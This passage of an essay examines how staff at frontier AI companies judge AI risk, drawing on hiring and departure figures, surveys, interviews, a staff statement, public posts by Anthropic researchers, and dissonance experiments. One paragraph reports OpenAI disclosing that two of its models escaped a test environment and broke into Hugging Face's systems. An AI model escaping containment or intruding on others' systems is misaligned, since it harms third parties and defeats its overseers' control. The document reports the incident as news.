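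According to leogao, people rarely lose their jobs for caring about extinction risk. The one arguable case leogao knew of was Leopold Aschenbrenner's, and leogao called the circumstances complicated. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI fired him for leaking information. More often, people felt sidelined or unhappy and chose to leave. Incentives also affect what the remaining safety researchers work on, because a safety project gets far more support if it also improves the product or prevents an embarrassing failure in a current model.

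All of this is one person's guess, as leogao says, about a company that had roughly doubled in size every year. That company is OpenAI, so the guess doesn't show how common such indifference is at Anthropic. It is still evidence against assuming that an AI company's employees share the fears their chief executive expresses in public.

Leogao considers the indifference among OpenAI staff normal, since most Amazon employees presumably don't have strong opinions about the future of delivery drones either. Another participant objected that OpenAI used to have plenty of people with strong opinions about safety, and that the remaining staff seem indifferent because such people left or never applied. Both explanations fit the present staff equally well, so choosing between them would require knowing what OpenAI's early employees believed and which of them left.

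### How growth dilutes the founders' views

Anthropic's research and engineering staff have been growing by about 152% a year, according to figures from the data company Zeki reported in *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026). At that rate, a company with 100 researchers and engineers would have 252 after one year and 635 after two. The table shows how quickly the original group becomes a minority if growth continues at that rate and nobody leaves.

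| Company | Yearly growth | Original group's share after one year | After two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 40% | 16% | 6% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 51% | 26% | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 79% | 62% | 49% |

Suppose the first 100 people at a company put overall AI risk at 25% on average and everyone who joins later puts it at 5%. If the company grew at Anthropic's rate, its average would fall to 13% after one year and 8% after two, even though nobody had become less worried. Growth would not change the average if the newcomers were as worried as the first 100.

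Many new hires come from large technology companies. The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter about the software industry, lists Google, Meta and Stripe as Anthropic's most common sources of recruits. According to Leogao, when a company grows fast, recruits from Google or Amazon can find one another and bring their old culture with them, forming "little googletowns and amazontowns" inside the company.

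Zeki's figures leave out customer-facing staff, whom the companies have also been hiring in large numbers. In *What do frontier AI companies' job postings reveal about their plans?*, Denain and Hutcheson (2026) of the research organisation Epoch AI analysed job openings in early March 2026. Over the previous year, the share of openings in sales and related work had risen from 17% to 31% at Anthropic and from 18% to 28% at OpenAI. Much of the increase came from technical jobs helping customers use AI, which rose from 5% to 11% of openings at Anthropic and from 11% to 17% at OpenAI. Sales and related work was now the largest category at both companies, while research made up only 12% of openings at Anthropic and 7% at OpenAI.

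Denain and Hutcheson point out that job openings are not the same as employees. One advertisement for a research engineer might lead to ten hires or none, and a company may advertise many sales jobs because it has few salespeople. But figures for existing staff show a similar trend. SignalFire's *State of Talent Report* (2026) covers six AI developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and finds that their mix of jobs is becoming more like that of large technology companies. Recruiting and human resources account for 9.2% of their staff, finance for 5.1% and legal work for 2.3%, all higher shares than at the large companies.

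Salespeople plausibly worry less about AI than researchers do, but this is an assumption. They are less likely to have chosen their career because of AI risk, and Billsberry's results suggest that people like them mostly apply for jobs because of the kind of work. A survey of all staff at a fast-growing company could therefore show falling concern even if its researchers were as worried as ever.

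Growth changes the average view in a staff survey more than it changes the company's decisions. A new salesperson doesn't judge whether an AI model is safe to release, and Van den Steen's model predicts that shared beliefs are strongest among a firm's most important employees. People who come for the pay are less likely to overrate the company's mission, so the newcomers may be more realistic about it. But someone who never cared much about the mission also has less reason to object when the company departs from it.

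### Who leaves, and what that does to the average

The best-known departures over safety took place at OpenAI in 2024. *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) reported that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI defines as autonomous systems able to do most economically valuable work. By August, about 16 were left. The figures came from Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had resigned that April and called the industry's race to build AGI "reckless". He was not a neutral source, but Goldman names ten other people who left, including co-founders Ilya Sutskever and John Schulman. An OpenAI spokesperson told Goldman that the company was proud of its record on safety.

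Sutskever and Jan Leike had led the Superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI far more capable than people. When both resigned in May, about 25 people remained on the team, according to Fortune (2024), and OpenAI dissolved it. In October, Miles Brundage left and OpenAI disbanded the AGI Readiness team he had led, moving its members to other teams, Fortune (2024) reported. These closures shouldn't be added to Kokotajlo's count, since some members of the Superalignment team stayed at OpenAI and did similar work elsewhere in it.

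Leike said publicly that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Kokotajlo suspected that many shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready to handle it. He described the departures as uncoordinated, with people "individually giving up". He had started thinking about leaving before the board briefly removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023, and later regretted not leaving sooner. So at any given time, a company probably employs some people who have already lost confidence in it.

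When the most worried people leave, the average estimate of risk among those who remain falls. Suppose a company has ten people who put overall AI risk at 50%, 40%, 30%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 5% and 5%. Their average is 18%. If the two most worried resign, the average of the other eight is 11.25%, though none of them has changed their mind. An outsider who surveyed the company before and after might conclude that working there had reassured people.

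If f is the share of staff who leave, the change is

fall in the average = f / (1 − f) × (leavers' average − original average).

In the example, f is 0.2 and the leavers' average is 45%, so the fall is 0.25 × 27, or 6.75 points.

The formula also shows that the same departures can change a small group's average far more than a company's. If 14 people leave a safety group of 30, as in Kokotajlo's count, and they were on average 10 points more worried than the whole group, the group's average falls by almost 9 points. If the same 14 people belong to a company of 1,000 and are 30 points more worried than its average employee, the company's average falls by less than half a point. Departures like those at OpenAI could therefore barely affect a staff survey and still greatly change the average view among the people whose job is to notice danger. Hiring equally worried replacements would undo this,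 but leogao's account suggests that such people are hard to recruit once a company has a reputation for sidelining them.

People who leave over safety aren't always the most worried about AI in general. Two colleagues may both put overall AI risk at 30%, which is also the staff average, but one leaves because she thinks the company makes things worse, while the other stays because he thinks it helps. Her resignation doesn't change the average risk estimate, but it raises the share of staff who think the company helps.

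Departures may also affect the people who stay. Kokotajlo warned of groupthink at AI companies, because what counts as a reasonable view depends on what the majority thinks and on people's incentives. When dissenters leave, the remaining doubters have less support and may change their views. This influence could add to the effect of selection.

But most departures probably have little to do with safety. Current and former Google DeepMind staff told Nolan that colleagues left because of large cash offers, frustration with Google's position in the AI race, low morale and the chance to own shares in OpenAI or Anthropic before those companies go public. Leogao guesses that very able people who care mainly about money quit after a few years to retire or start a company. If they are less worried than average, their leaving raises the average level of worry among the remaining staff. The number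 of departures therefore can't show how views within a company are changing.

### Who stays

The most widely quoted retention figures come from SignalFire's *State of Tech Talent Report* (2025), which found that 80% of Anthropic's recruits were still there after two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire is a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and promotes its talent tracking as an advantage over other investors, so it has an interest in publishing striking findings. Its figures come from LinkedIn profiles, which can be wrong or out of date. The difference between Anthropic and DeepMind is too small to support any conclusion about their missions.

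Zeki's more recent figures show a larger gap. In 2025 Anthropic hired 22 researchers and engineers for each one who left, against 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta, according to Nolan. DeepMind's ratio fell from about 12 in the spring of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Fast growth raises this ratio even if people leave at the same rate. If Anthropic and OpenAI had both grown at their usual rates and lost 20% of the people they had at the start of the year, their ratios would have been 8.6 and 5.9. OpenAI's actual ratio is close to that, but Anthropic's is far higher, so Anthropic seems to keep its researchers unusually well.

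Employees may stay at the company because they believe in its mission, or because they own shares that may soon be worth a great deal. SignalFire gives more ordinary reasons, such as autonomy, flexible work and a product that engineers like. Low turnover is a sign of agreement if people stay because they agree with the company. But if they stay for the shares, the company may be keeping doubters who would otherwise have left, and its staff may be more divided than the retention figures suggest.

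SignalFire also puts Anthropic's offer acceptance rate at 95%. Few candidates can therefore be declining offers because they think the company is harmful, but most people who would decline for that reason would never have applied.

### When people move between companies

Some people who left OpenAI over safety went to another frontier company. Leike, for example, joined Anthropic, taking his views with him (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way. For DeepMind the ratio was nearly 11 to 1, though DeepMind was larger and older, with more people to lose. Zeki found that in the year to August 2026, 25% of the researchers and engineers who left DeepMind went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI.

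These moves can change the average view at each company without changing the average across the industry. Suppose a product-focused company has ten people who put overall AI risk at 10% on average, and a safety-focused company has ten who put it at 30%. A researcher whose own estimate is 20% moves from the first company to the second. Her estimate is above the first company's average and below the second's, so both averages fall, to 8.9% and 29.1%. Surveys taken before and after the move would show concern falling at both companies, even though none of the twenty people had changed their estimate.

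## What staff of AI companies say they believe

No published survey seems to have put the same question to random samples of frontier AI company staff and their peers, which would be the cleanest way to learn whether the staff worry more. Researchers have run large surveys that include some company staff without identifying them, and have interviewed a few staff at length. More than a thousand staff have signed a public statement, and a handful have posted their own estimates. Nearly all of this evidence concerns overall AI risk, with much less on own-model risk or the strategy belief.

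### Surveys

In autumn 2023, Grace, Stewart and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had recently published at six leading AI venues for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They asked respondents to suppose that machines would one day do every task better and more cheaply than people, and to give probabilities for outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, was 5%, the mean was 9%, and 38% of respondents gave at least 10%.

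Randomly chosen groups of respondents also answered more direct questions. One group estimated the probability that AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and its median was 5%. Another estimated the probability that this would happen because people couldn't control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. The second outcome is one case of the first, so it can't be more likely, and the wording probably accounts for most of the difference. Grace and colleagues cite an experiment in which college graduates' estimates of AI risk differed by a factor of nearly a million depending on how the researchers asked. A gap between a figure in an employee's social media post and a survey median may therefore not reflect a difference in belief.

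Only 15% of the people whom Grace and colleagues contacted took part. If worried researchers are k times as likely to reply as the rest, then

true odds of being worried = observed odds / k.

If anyone who gave at least 10% counts as worried, 38% of respondents were worried, which gives odds of 0.38/0.62, or 0.61. The true share would be about 23% if worried people were twice as likely as others to reply, and about 55% if they were half as likely. In the journal version, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe steps they took to evaluate bias, but nobody can directly observe what the people who didn't reply believe.

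Splitting the respondents into industry and academia wouldn't help much either, because "industry" includes anyone who publishes AI research from a bank, a carmaker or a chip designer, and most of these people have never worked on a frontier model. A more useful clue is that respondents who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher estimates. Staff of a safety-focused company presumably think about it a good deal, so their estimates would probably be above the median. It isn't clear whether thinking about AI risk makes people more worried or people who are already worried think about it more.

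The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers and economists, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Its summary of the April and May 2026 round, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), compares these groups but doesn't separate staff of AI companies from the other experts. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* covers another round, in which the median expert put the chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 at 10% if AI capabilities advance rapidly by 2030. The survey defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

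The median expert on the panel expected AGI in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. Company staff who have spoken publicly often expect AGI or something more capable within a few years. Some of the disagreement about danger in the next decade may therefore be about timing, and the staff could turn out to be right about that. The panel's median expert predicted that by the end of 2026 the best AI model would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. A preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

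The closest thing to a survey of company staff dates from May 2021, when a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, sent two questions to about 117 people. They worked on long-term AI risk at OpenAI, DeepMind and several non-profit and academic groups, or had recently left OpenAI. 44 people replied. Their median estimates were a 20% chance that the future would be drastically worse than it could have been because humanity did too little technical safety research, and a 30% chance that it would be drastically worse because AI systems did not do what the people deploying them intended.

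Both figures are well above 5%, but the questions covered any drastic loss of value, including futures in which people survive. The recipients had also already chosen to work on AI risk, so high answers were to be expected. Nobody who replied named DeepMind as their employer. The survey is mainly useful as a record of what the field's safety specialists thought before AI companies employed thousands of people.

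AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for the protection of AI company employees, invites staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI to answer an anonymous survey. It includes trivial questions that only insiders should be able to answer, to catch impostors. The main questions are about what concerns staff could raise, how their companies handle them and what stops people from speaking up. Respondents needn't name their employer and AIWI does not intend to compare companies, so even many responses would reveal little about whether Anthropic's staff are more worried than OpenAI's.

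### Interviews

Severin Field surveyed 111 AI experts for a study published in 2025 and later led interviews that did separate company staff from academics. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger invited 182 researchers and interviewed the 25 who agreed, in August and September 2025. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, nine were academics, and five worked at non-profits or elsewhere in industry.

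The interviews were about the possibility of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems develop better AI systems, ever faster, until the process no longer needs people. All seven company researchers had thought about this and said it came up regularly at work. One was impressed that the company's leaders raised the worries themselves and encouraged staff to think about them. Academics had often given it little thought, and a PhD student said that anyone who raised it in academic circles risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

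Most company researchers saw a clear path of steady improvements from today's models to ones that automate AI research. Academics more often thought this would need a conceptual breakthrough, and the four former company researchers were divided. One of the seven company researchers objected to the all-or-nothing picture of self-improvement and expected a gradual change that was already under way.

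Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Those who expressed little concern were largely academics, usually because they thought technical limits would prevent explosive progress. The two groups seem to disagree more about whether an intelligence explosion will happen than about whether it would be dangerous. If that holds more widely, people who work on frontier models tend to give higher estimates of overall AI risk, mainly because they expect AI to become more capable.

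Participants explained the divide in different ways. Company researchers said that "deep believers" often leave academia for frontier companies. A former company researcher said that people inside had seen how fast the technology moved, and had heard many arguments that it would stall which turned out to be false. Sceptics said that companies depend on investors and can gain by exaggerating what their systems will do. The interviews can't show how much each factor contributes, because Field and colleagues interviewed participants only once and have no record of what participants believed before taking their jobs.

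The way participants were recruited may also have skewed the results. Ten came through personal contacts and recommendations, including connections from a training programme for AI safety researchers. Another seven had written papers that turned up in searches for terms such as "intelligence explosion". Academics recruited this way have probably thought about the idea more than most of their colleagues, so the real gap between companies and universities may be wider than the interviews suggest. But company researchers who find the subject silly are also less likely to spend an hour discussing it, which would make the companies look more united than they are. Field alone developed the categories for the answers, and the team used Anthropic's Claude to sort participants' positions for the charts.

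The views people express also depend on where they work. A worried academic may keep quiet to avoid looking like a crackpot, while a sceptic at a company whose leaders talk openly about the danger may keep quiet to avoid seeming naive. Both pressures would make the stated views of academics and company staff differ more than their private views.

The journalist Jasmine Sun has reported on the private views of researchers at frontier companies, with whom she has held hour-long, off-the-record conversations. In June 2026 she told the podcast host Zershaaneh Qureshi that she asks each of them what advice they would give an ordinary 17-year-old. Almost all, whatever their politics or opinion of AI, said they had no idea, and many expected AI to displace large numbers of workers within a few years. Their reasons for building it anyway included optimism about what it could do for humanity, a belief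 that it was coming regardless, and a wish to secure their own future before it arrived.

Someone can believe that AI is coming regardless without holding the strategy belief, so some of these researchers may work at a company they consider no better than its rivals.

Sun also met influential people in AI who were indifferent to whether humans stay in control, or even preferred that AI systems take over. She doesn't think this view is common inside the companies, but it makes risk estimates harder to interpret. Someone who would welcome AI systems as humanity's successors might give a low probability of catastrophe while expecting an outcome that most people would call catastrophic.

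Sun's conversations were off the record, so nobody else can check them, and she gives no counts. Some of the researchers were her friends or acquaintances. But a promise of anonymity removes some of the pressure to repeat the company's position, and many people gave her the same answer about the 17-year-old despite their different politics.

### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, more than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies published a short statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The statement says that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that there is a real risk of capabilities accelerating "beyond our ability to understand or control the resulting systems". Since competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, it asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools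 needed to control the pace, but does not ask anyone to slow down yet.

OpenAI had just disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the incident had alarmed people inside and outside the companies. Some people may therefore have signed in reaction to that month's news, and a survey a few weeks earlier would have missed that reaction.

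*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, with 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Andrew Trask counted the signatures again that evening and divided each company's count by its number of employees on LinkedIn. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* reproduces Trask's figures.

| Company | Signatures | Employees on LinkedIn | Share who signed |
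|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

An Anthropic employee was therefore about three times as likely to have signed as an OpenAI employee, and five times as likely as a Google DeepMind employee. LinkedIn headcounts are unreliable, since some staff have no profile and some former staff never update theirs. But Anthropic would have needed about 16,300 employees for its rate to match OpenAI's, and LinkedIn's count is unlikely to be off by that much.

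The headcount of 10,219 for Google must be roughly DeepMind's alone, because Google employs far more people than that. But the signatories include people from elsewhere in Google, such as its cloud business, so the rate among DeepMind staff must be lower than 1.9%, and the rate across Google lower still. Trask also counted signatures by searching the web page for each company's name, which counts a person twice if their job title repeats the name. Meta had 62 signatures in the saved copy, but Trask's figures include no headcount for it.

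A signature required agreement and also some effort:

share who sign = share who agree × share of those who agree who sign.

Even if 60% of the staff at both Anthropic and OpenAI agreed with the statement, the figures would be the same if 16% of those who agreed at Anthropic signed it, compared with 5.6% at OpenAI. That could happen if the organisers had more friends at Anthropic, or if news of the statement spread faster there. Mowshowitz thought that the organisers had concentrated on senior people, which would raise the signing rate at companies where they knew more senior staff. Anthropic may also employ a larger proportion of researchers, who are more likely than salespeople to have heard about the statement on its first day.

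Company endorsement made signing easier. Anthropic publicly supported the statement, and its chief executive and several co-founders signed it. OpenAI also endorsed it, and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and chief research officer, Mark Chen, signed. Employees who signed were therefore agreeing with senior colleagues rather than contradicting them. At Anthropic, where hundreds of names were visible, some people may have signed because they didn't want to be missing from the list.

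Anonymous signatures offer a partial check on this, because they earn nobody credit with colleagues. Almost a quarter of the signatures in the saved copy were anonymous. These signatories presumably agreed with the statement, and may have worried about how a manager, a future employer or the public would react to their names. The views of staff who didn't sign are harder to infer. Some will have disagreed, others will have been on holiday, and a few may have thought the statement too weak.

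The statement was mild. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose criticism Mowshowitz quotes, complained that it was "softpedaling". He objected that the opening sentence said only that a good outcome "is not guaranteed", when by his account experts disagree about whether the chance of destroying civilisation is 2% to 20% or above 90%. Mowshowitz agreed that the wording was soft but defended it as necessary to get so many signatures.

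The signatures are limited evidence of what the signatories believe. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he signed to make sure the option of changing pace existed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon urgently want an internationally coordinated slowdown or an indefinite ban on AI development. Vie McCoy, also of OpenAI, opposed stopping and promised to fight any permanent pause. Someone who put the overall risk from AI at 1% and someone who put it at 60% could both have signed in good conscience, because preparing for a danger is worthwhile even if it is unlikely.

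The difference between the companies is still evidence that concern is more common at Anthropic than at OpenAI, and it fits leogao's account of OpenAI's staff. It is weaker evidence of how either compares with researchers elsewhere, since only employees of AI companies could sign. When Grace and colleagues asked researchers in 2023 what speed of AI progress would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress and 38% chose faster progress. This may not mean they were less cautious than the signatories, because the survey asked a different question almost three years earlier.

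Signing a statement doesn't show what a person believes about strategy. Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger signed the same statement while both were researchers at Anthropic. Six weeks later, Coxon resigned and accused the company of acting irresponsibly. Hubinger agreed with him about the danger but stayed.

### Coxon, Hubinger and Marks

Coxon announced his resignation on X on 8 September 2026. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. In posts quoted by TheWrap (2026), he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He said that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

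Coxon, who had worked at both companies, said that many people at OpenAI had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". He said that people at Anthropic understood the stakes well but were locked in a race, because they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. His account suggests that this belief about strategy is widespread at Anthropic. He had rejected the belief himself and had no obvious reason to make his former colleagues sound more principled than they were.

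Few outsiders can compare the two companies, so his account deserves some weight. But he saw them at different times and from one kind of team, and OpenAI's staff may have become more worried since he left, particularly after the Hugging Face incident. He also chose to move from OpenAI to Anthropic, and people are more likely to do that if they already think OpenAI doesn't take the danger seriously enough.

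Two current employees publicly supported Coxon. Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability of this happening within the next decade at more than 10%. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) and was not clearly on track to produce one.

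In the same post, Hubinger said he considered the risk from present models low. He worried about superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he said was happening faster than Anthropic had expected. Like the imaginary engineer Ana, he rates the overall risk from AI as high but the risk from his own company's models as low. He attached no number to "low", so nobody can later check whether he was right. An Anthropic employee also has a clearer conflict of interest on this claim than on any other in the post.

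Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, observed that Hubinger's figure was close to one from a 2022 survey. The typical machine learning researcher in that survey gave a 10% chance that losing control of AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe, but the question had no time limit. When Grace and colleagues asked in 2023 about extinction or a similar disaster from AI within the next hundred years, the median answer was 5%. Hubinger's minimum is 10% within ten years, which makes him considerably more worried than the typical published AI researcher.

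Samuel Marks, who leads an oversight research team at Anthropic, also responded, stressing that he was speaking for himself. He wrote that AI developers continued despite the risk because of commercial incentives and because they believed they were racing against less responsible rivals. He said many staff desperately wanted to slow down. According to The New Republic's *Anthropic Insiders Casually Admit AI Could “Kill All Humans”*, he also included the July statement in his posts. He added that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are".

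If Marks is right that senior staff are more concerned, one possible reason is that they often joined early, and people hired since may be less concerned on average. Senior staff may also see more unreleased models and internal test results, and have reason to be alarmed by them. If owning shares made people complacent about AI in general, senior staff would probably be less concerned than others, since they tend to own the most. They could still be complacent about their own company's models.

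But Marks gave an impression, without figures, and a safety researcher probably deals mostly with senior people who care about safety. Even insiders can misjudge what their colleagues believe. The researcher who ran the 2021 survey had predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would see more than a 10% chance of permanent and drastic harm from unsolved technical safety problems. When he asked a similar question, only 11 of the 19 relevant respondents (58%) gave a figure that high. The same caution applies to Coxon's claim about what "the people building AI" believe, especially as leogao thought most OpenAI staff did not take the danger seriously.

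Some other current and former employees have been more pessimistic than Hubinger. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of DeepMind and OpenAI, who put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. It also cites a press report that Marcus Williams of OpenAI put the risk at 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. According to Axios, Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI and joined its board the day after Coxon's post, expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without better alignment, in which case "most people could die".

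These estimates come from people who chose to publish them, and someone who thinks the risk is 2% has little reason to publish one. They show that some well-informed people are very worried, but not what the average employee thinks. Averaging them would be meaningless, because each person attached different conditions and a different time limit.

### Are the warnings marketing?

News of Coxon's resignation reached more than 100 million people, weeks before Anthropic expected to sell shares to the public. Axios reported that many commentators treated Hubinger's reply as either a terrible mistake or an attempt to advertise through fear. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) explained that sceptics think AI companies talk about threats to humanity partly to make their products seem all-powerful. An investor who hears that a company may soon build something that could take over the world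 might conclude that the company is very valuable.

Coxon denied that his warning was a "marketing stunt". He said that executives and senior researchers tone down their language for the press to sound sensible, and are more frightened in private. His denial proves little, since someone taking part in a stunt would also deny it, but other evidence can support or undermine his claim about private fear.

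Sun's off-the-record interviews give some support to the view that staff sincerely hold these fears. The researchers she interviewed were pessimistic about jobs when they had no audience to impress, though fear of job losses is different from fear of extinction. Anonymous disclosures also support this view, because a company that wanted to advertise through its staff's fears would not need them to hide their names. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* lists 30 selected cases from March 2025 to February 2026, of which 16 concerned AI safety. Because AIWI selected the cases, the proportion does not show how many employees have such concerns.

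Coxon's and Hubinger's statements would also make poor advertising. A marketing department might want the public to hear that AI will soon be superhuman, but hardly that the company is acting irresponsibly or has no plan for controlling what it builds. Coxon urged other researchers to consider whether they should keep their heads down, which could lead both companies to lose staff. The political reaction was also hostile, with Senator Bernie Sanders citing the warnings in support of legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence.

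The timing is weaker evidence for the charge than it looks. Researchers had given similar estimates in surveys for years, and many of them had no frontier model to sell. An earlier wave of resignations and warnings from staff at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies came in February, as Axios (2026) reported at the time.

Sun told Qureshi that when she writes about what AI can do, her editors almost always ask whether the claims are just marketing. To find out, she asks people with different interests, including academics, policy specialists from both parties and independent experts. When they agree with the companies about a danger, she thinks it is probably not hype. This method works better for cyberattacks, which outsiders can investigate, than for superintelligence, where even the experts on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel have no system to examine.

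The marketing charge is most plausible as a claim about how companies use sincere beliefs. Anthropic can hire people who are already worried, let them speak, and gain a reputation for both honesty and powerful technology. Hubinger's view that the future is frightening but present models pose little risk would suit a company that sells present models, even if he reached both conclusions honestly. His fear of superintelligence may be well founded, but his reassurance about Anthropic's current models needs its own evidence.

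## How commitment to an employer could lower a risk estimate

Selection alone can make staff too optimistic about their employer's models, but the job itself may also lower their estimates of the danger without giving them any new evidence. Psychologists and economists have both described how people sometimes adjust a belief because the new one is easier to live with, but their accounts differ on whose beliefs will change most. The main experimental method behind the psychological account has also done badly in its largest test.

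### Cognitive dissonance

In his 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, the psychologist Leon Festinger proposed that people feel discomfort when two things they know or believe conflict, and that they look for ways to reduce it. An engineer who thinks AI might kill everyone but spends her days making it more capable has such a conflict. She can hardly deny what she does for a living, so it may be easier to lower her estimate of the risk.

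Festinger and Carlsmith (1959), in *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, treated the amount of dissonance as depending on the ratio

D / (D + C),

where D is the total weight of the thoughts that conflict with an action and C is the total weight of those that justify it. If both are 1, the ratio is 1/2. If a good excuse raises C to 4, the ratio falls to 1/5, and the person has much less need to change their mind. This leads to a surprising prediction. People who receive a lot of money for saying something they don't believe should change their opinion less than people who receive a little.

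To test this, Festinger and Carlsmith had 71 male students at Stanford spend an hour on deliberately dull tasks. Each student spent half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray with 12 spools, and another half hour turning 48 square pegs a quarter turn at a time. The experimenter then told some of the students that an assistant had failed to turn up. He offered them either $1 or $20 to take the assistant's place and tell the next participant that the tasks had been fun. The next participant was really an undergraduate working for the researchers. Students in a control group were not asked to lie. Afterward, an interviewer who didn't know which group a student was in asked him to rate the tasks from −5 (extremely dull) to +5 (extremely enjoyable).

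| Group | Average rating of the tasks |
|---|---|
| Told no lie | −0.45 |
| Lied for $1 | +1.35 |
| Lied for $20 | −0.05 |

The $1 group differed significantly from both other groups, while the $20 group did not differ significantly from the students who told no lie. Festinger and Carlsmith concluded that $20 was enough reason to lie, whereas students paid only $1 reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been quite enjoyable.

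Each group in the table has 20 students because Festinger and Carlsmith left out 11 of the original 71. Some of the 11 had become suspicious, and others had refused the money or told the next participant the truth. The exclusions included seven of the 27 students in the $1 group and four of the 24 in the $20 group. Leaving out people who resist can make a group look easier to persuade than it was. Similarly, when worried employees resign, the remaining staff can look as if they had been reassured.

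The prediction about payment contradicts the usual worry about AI companies, which is that the staff with the most valuable shares have the strongest motive to think well of the company. According to dissonance theory, a highly paid engineer can tell himself he is doing the work for the money and go on thinking it is dangerous. A researcher who took a pay cut for the sake of the mission can't explain the choice that way, and so has more need to believe in the mission. Shares don't fit the experiment neatly, though. The students were paid $20 whatever they came to think of the tasks, but shares are worth more if the company does well, which gives their owner a continuing reason to hope that it will.

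### The replication

Later researchers mostly varied how free people felt to refuse, rather than the payment. They typically asked students to write an essay against their own opinion, reminding some that they could decline and telling others to write it. Those who felt free to decline had no excuse for what they had written, so researchers expected them to change their minds more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues tested this with 4,898 students at 39 laboratories in 19 countries (*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, 2024). They based their design on a 1983 experiment by Croyle and Cooper, which had only ten people in each group and found a very large effect of 2.4 standard deviations. In the new study, one group argued for raising tuition fees, an unpopular idea, after a reminder that they could refuse. A second group was told to argue for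 it, and a third wrote about other university policies that a committee should look into. Everyone then rated their agreement with raising fees from 1 to 9.

| Group | Average agreement after writing | Average change from an earlier survey |
|---|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 | +1.00 |
| Argued for the policy on instruction | 2.66 | +0.97 |
| Wrote about other policies | 2.14 | +0.47 |

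Freedom to refuse had no detectable effect on agreement. The 95% confidence interval ran from −0.10 to 0.04 standard deviations, so even a small effect in the predicted direction is unlikely. Writing the arguments changed agreement by about a quarter of a standard deviation. These figures come from the 3,822 participants who remained after exclusions. This time, Vaidis and colleagues kept people who had disobeyed the essay instructions in the main analysis, but leaving them out gave the same pattern.

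Participants who had argued against their own views also reported feeling more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who had written about other policies, which supports part of Festinger's theory. But among people who had been free to refuse, those who felt worse agreed less with the policy, while one might expect them to agree more if discomfort drives people to change their minds. Vaidis and colleagues warn against reading much into this, because they hadn't designed the study to examine feelings, and someone who has already changed their mind may no longer feel bad.

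Critics objected that the instructed group hadn't felt forced, so perhaps its members experienced dissonance too. On average, they rated their freedom to refuse at 4.4 out of 9, close to the middle of the scale. Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024) reply in *When Replication Fails* that nine earlier studies had even higher ratings in the equivalent group and still reported the classic effect. Other critics reanalysed the data and found that essay writers who felt freer had changed their minds more. Sleegers and colleagues answer that people with strong opinions may both feel less free when arguing against those opinions and be less likely to change them.

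Sleegers and colleagues agree that they haven't disproved the theory, since they tested only one method. But they also show that the earlier evidence from that method was weak. Nearly all of the about 100 experiments they list had fewer than 35 people in each group.

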